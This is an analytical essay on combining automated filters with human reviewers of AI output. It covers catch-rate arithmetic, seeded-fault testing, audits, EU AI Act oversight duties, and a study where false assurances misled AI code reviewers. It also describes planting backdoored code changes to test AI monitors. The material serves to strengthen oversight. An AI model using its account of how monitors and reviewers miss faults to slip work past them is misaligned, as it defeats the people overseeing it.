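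People also tend to overlook this overlap, treating an AI's advice as independent of what they already know when it isn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A reviewer who makes this mistake will treat the filter's pass and their own failure to find a problem as independent evidence that an output is safe. In the example, the reviewer would expect about 0.02% of the approved outputs to be bad, but the true figure with fully shared blind spots is about 0.1%. Shoppers don't have this problem with prices, which they can read as easily as a government inspector can.

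### What an employer can do

An employer can train reviewers, audit their decisions and tell them what to read, while nobody can order a shopper to compare milk prices. This is the best reason to expect reviewers to stay more attentive than shoppers. In Cymek's experiment on shared monitoring, for example, people who expected individual feedback did not slack off.

Information and instructions alone may not be enough. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters, correctly, that their AI was right more than 99% of the time. They still made the correct decision only about 85% of the time, though they would have been right almost every time if they had copied the AI. Training has limits too. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy said that teaching people to combine several pieces of uncertain information is "a hard task".

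Reviewers also need enough time. Reading the 9,920 outputs that pass the 80% filter, at three minutes each, takes 496 hours. If the employer allows 100 hours, the reviewer has about 36 seconds for each output, regardless of the instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents produce more than people can review, approval can become a reflex, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

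More review hours cost money, and the employer may not bear the full harm of a missed fault either. A company has a strong reason to pay for careful review when a fault could lose its own records, but less reason when only other people's records are at risk, unless customers, courts or regulators make it pay for the damage.

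## How should a filter and its reviewers be designed and tested together?

An organisation that buys a filter usually learns its catch rate. That rate can be a poor guide to the share of bad outputs that get past both the filter and the reviewer, which is what matters to the organisation's customers.

Suppose that of every 100 bad outputs, 50 have crude faults and 50 have subtle ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the crude faults and 40% of the subtle ones, and is equally careful with or without a filter. Without a filter, 35 bad outputs get past the reviewer. Adding a filter that catches all the crude faults and none of the subtle ones reduces that number to 30. A filter that instead catches 30 of the subtle faults and nothing else reduces it to 17, even though its catch rate is only 30%, compared with 50% for the first filter.

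AI systems with similar unaided accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other needed 29.6%.

### The break-even point

As before, *f* is the filter's catch rate, *r* is the reviewer's catch rate with no filter, and *s* is the reviewer's catch rate on what the filter lets through. The filter reduces the number of bad outputs that get out only if (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) is less than 1 − *r*. Solving for *s* gives the reviewer's break-even catch rate:

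*s* > (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Filter's catch rate | Break-even if the reviewer alone catches 74% | Break-even if the reviewer alone catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 86% |
| 50% | 48% | 80% |
| 70% | 13% | 67% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% |

If a reviewer catches 74% alone and a filter catches 50%, the reviewer must still catch 48% of what the filter misses for the two together to match the reviewer alone. The constant-price model of attention predicts almost exactly 48%, so in that model the drop in the reviewer's catch rate cancels out the filter's benefit.

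### A trial that would measure it

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes nearly the right measurement. AI companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and count the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers notice, which is (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). They would also record how long it takes to flag, review and fix a problem. To learn whether the monitors help, a company would also need to measure *r*, using a group of reviewers who work without them.

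That group need not put customers at risk. Its reviewers would judge each output without the filter, and the company would then run the filter silently and fix whatever it caught. Separate groups are better than switching the filter on and off for the same people, because reviewers used to a filter may stay less careful for a while without it.

Running the filter silently also shows why a reviewer's catch rate changed. Suppose the researchers plant the same 200 faults in both groups' work, and the filter catches 100 of them. Reviewers without the filter catch 148 of the 200, including 60 of the 100 that the filter misses. Reviewers behind the filter catch 45 of those 100, so their catch rate is 45%, compared with 74% for the other group. Of that 29-point gap, 14 points arise because the faults the filter misses are harder to catch, and 15 come from working behind the filter. In total, 55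 faults get out with the filter and 52 without it.

Chance could easily produce a difference of three. If 26% of faults get out without the filter, the researchers need about 145 planted faults per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 13%, and about 770 to detect a fall to 20%. They will need more if some reviewers are much better than others.

Testers can't simply plant faults more densely, because people notice common faults more easily than rare ones. If 1% of outputs are already bad, planting one fault in every 1,000 outputs barely changes the fault rate, but each group then needs 145,000 outputs to include 145 planted faults. Planting one in every 200 cuts this to 29,000 outputs, or about 1,450 hours of reading at three minutes each. However, it also raises the fault rate to about 1.5%, which may make the reviewers more alert than usual.

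### Planting faults in ordinary work

Seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real items, can also be a permanent part of the job. At many airports, software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. One reason may be that the projected images can look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat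 Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that about a third had visible flaws or showed unrealistic situations.

Seeded errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, students found 68% of the real targets in ordinary rounds and 76% in rounds that also contained planted ones. However, those rounds used many plants, between a sixth and a quarter of the pictures.

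The improvement also depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted letters matched one target, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew students towards similar-looking shapes without making them inspect more of the picture. If reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, planting crude faults would train them to find what the filter already catches. The planted faults should therefore resemble those the filter misses.

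Such errors are hard to make. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers, but the first set was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Seeded errors also bring risks. Someone has to remove every one that a reviewer misses, and Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who are told that no threat was projected may assume the bag is safe.

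The biggest cost of seeding errors may be the reviewer's time. In the constant-price example, a reviewer behind an 80% filter reads nothing, and 20 bad outputs in 10,000 get out. Suppose the employer adds 200 seeded errors that the reviewer can't tell from real faults, and missing one costs the reviewer as much as missing a real fault. The reviewer starts reading again and stops about 18 of the 20 real faults, but the extra attention and needless blocks cost about $14,000, or roughly $800 for each real fault stopped. If reading an output in full instead costs the reviewer 25 cents, that falls to about $130. Either way, seeding would be wasteful if a fault did only $100 of harm, but easily worthwhile if a fault could delete a customer's records.

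### Auditing what has passed

In a random audit, someone re-reads a random sample of approved outputs and counts the faults that both the filter and the reviewer missed. This avoids the problem of unrealistic planted faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record the defects in randomly selected outputs, how severe they are, how long they took to find, and what kind of human review each output had. These records would not show that one kind of review is better than another, because companies probably review risky work more closely.

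Audits take a lot of work when faults are rare. If 0.2% of approved outputs are bad, an auditor must read about 1,150 of them, which takes about 58 hours, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one bad output. Auditors can also miss the same subtle faults as everyone else. But audits can correct a reviewer who trusts the filter too much, reads nothing, and so never learns of the filter's mistakes.

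### Telling reviewers what is left to them

The easiest remedy is to state which faults the filter doesn't cover, but there is little direct evidence that this works. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had such a warning and still failed to fix most of the silent faults.

A more specific statement might work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The statement "These tests do not cover refunds" leaves the programmer to work out what to do, but a ready-made test with a charge and an equal refund would take seconds to run.

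An employer could also assign each checker different faults to look for. This can matter a lot, as the example of crude and subtle faults above shows. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, different AI models tended to catch different errors, so combining their reviews was a good strategy. A person and a filter may not complement each other as well. And a reviewer told to look only for tax errors may miss a privacy problem that nobody was assigned to find.

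### Judging before seeing the verdict

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by hiding it until they have recorded their own. *AI Watchdog* reports that these designs have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They worked least well for people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that earlier research found the most effective designs were often the ones people considered frustrating or cumbersome.

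Slowing people down may not help much if they still expect to find nothing. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to stop people from missing rare targets, including making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Hiding the verdict suits filters that flag outputs for a reviewer to decide on, like the AI that produces the alerts in German breast screening. It suits blocking filters less well, because a reviewer who receives an output already knows that it passed. And if reviewers must judge every output before seeing the filter's verdict, the filter can't save them much time.

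### Making misses count

Reviewers bear little of the harm from a missed fault, so an employer can try to hold them accountable for the faults they miss. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Expecting individual feedback had a similar effect in Cymek's study of shared monitoring.

Judging reviewers fairly takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a first indication of who was better, provided the images were hard enough. When a score has consequences for the individual, they recommend a stricter standard, which took an average of 214 projected threats to meet. If one in every 50 outputs contained a seeded error, a reviewer would have to read about 10,700 outputs to encounter 214 errors, which would take about 535 hours. Judging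 people on the two or three real faults that happen to be found would mostly reward luck.

Holding reviewers accountable is also unfair if they could not have done better. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person appears to be in control but isn't. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to make an independent judgement, and whether they can change what happens.

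### Examining what people understand

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose examining the reviewers instead of the outputs. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and at short notice question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain the work's design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions, without an AI answering for them. Each important part would need at least one person who understood it. If nobody understood a part, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until someone could explain it.

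A few audits can reveal a widespread problem. If the responsible people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. But a second person consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use. People may be reading less carefully, or AI may be adding long stretches of routine code that need few comments.

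Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. The audits would miss some failures, because a programmer can explain a billing system correctly and still not notice that it doesn't handle refunds. They are better suited to finding teams that have stopped following their AI's work than to catching individual faults.

### Do AI reviewers avoid the problem?

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether false reassurance can mislead AI reviewers. They ran 16,572 audits of computer code, using 11 configurations of AI models from four companies. The models had to decide whether a function contained a security flaw. They also saw notes from a code-analysis program, some of which the researchers had made false.

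A false assurance described a missing safety check as present, and a false alarm described an existing check as missing. One false assurance, for example, cited a check on line 12, although line 12 did something else. Reading the code was enough to expose either kind of false claim.

False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. With one DeepSeek model, false assurances cut detection from 75% to 64%, while false alarms raised the share of safe functions it cleared from 67% to 79%. The alarms seem to have prompted the model to look for the check, which it then found. The same model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

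When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it was able to expose both, but in the ordinary audits it mostly failed to check the assurances, much as people who review after a filter may stop looking.

The comparison may exaggerate the harm. The true notes on flawed code often included a warning about the missing check, and the false assurances replaced it, so some of the drop could come from losing that warning. For the DeepSeek model, true notes about the relevant code raised detection by about six points over no notes, though this could be chance. Liu and Gao also ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and tested none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models may be harder to mislead.

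Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% in the second, and the smaller rise could be chance. Asking the model to reach a verdict before it saw the notes, the equivalent of cognitive forcing, also did little against false assurances.

Checking each claim against the code in a separate step, then giving the main audit a list of the claims that the code contradicted, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. For a model from Alibaba, the gain was six points and not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests to the model.

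A simpler option is not to tell the AI reviewer what the filter decided. Leaving the verdict out of an AI reviewer's instructions is easy, whereas employers can hardly keep a filter secret from their staff. In Liu and Gao's experiment, this would have reduced accuracy very little, because showing all the true notes improved it by only two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What European law requires

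Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system.

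These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

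Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but not to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should have it. The provider designs the system, but its customer decides how much time reviewers get and what happens when they disagree with the system. The customer must assign competent people to oversee the system, but Article 14 gives it no duty concerning automation bias.

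Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that an official relied too much on an AI requires knowing what the right decision was, and often nobody does. Seeded errors could help, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. A regulator could ask for the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch with and without the system's advice, which would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

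The Act's rules are stricter for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but does not explicitly require a person to read every output.

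### When to drop human review

If a filter is good enough, it may be best to take reviewers off routine reviewing. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the commands it missed, the rate for the company's paid testers, the combined catch rate would rise only to about 90.5%, and the reviewers would have to answer a long stream of requests to achieve that.

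The same can be true of more careful reviewers. Reading everything that passes the 80% filter takes 496 hours, which costs $24,800 at $50 an hour. Reviewers who catch 30% of the 20 remaining bad outputs find six, at a cost of about $4,100 per output caught. That is worth paying if the typical fault wipes a database, but not if it is a wrong date in a newsletter. A nominal review can also do harm if customers or colleagues become less careful because they believe someone has read the work.

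Some AI companies are already moving this way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a description of Anthropic's development process by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, in which automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. They object that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until it has been shown to be adequate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewing finished outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and argues for closer supervision while the agent works. That argument supports moving reviewers to the points where they can prevent irreversible damage, but only weakly supports keeping them on routine approvals.

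The most serious objection to dropping routine review is that nobody may notice when the filter gets worse. If an update to the AI cut the filter's catch rate from 80% to 40%, auditors who missed nothing would expect to find about six faults, instead of two, in a random 1,000 of the outputs that passed. Reading that sample takes 50 hours, compared with 496 for every output that passed. The auditors could still miss a smaller decline or a rare fault that does enormous damage, so an organisation that drops routine review should still require a person to approve actions it can't undo.
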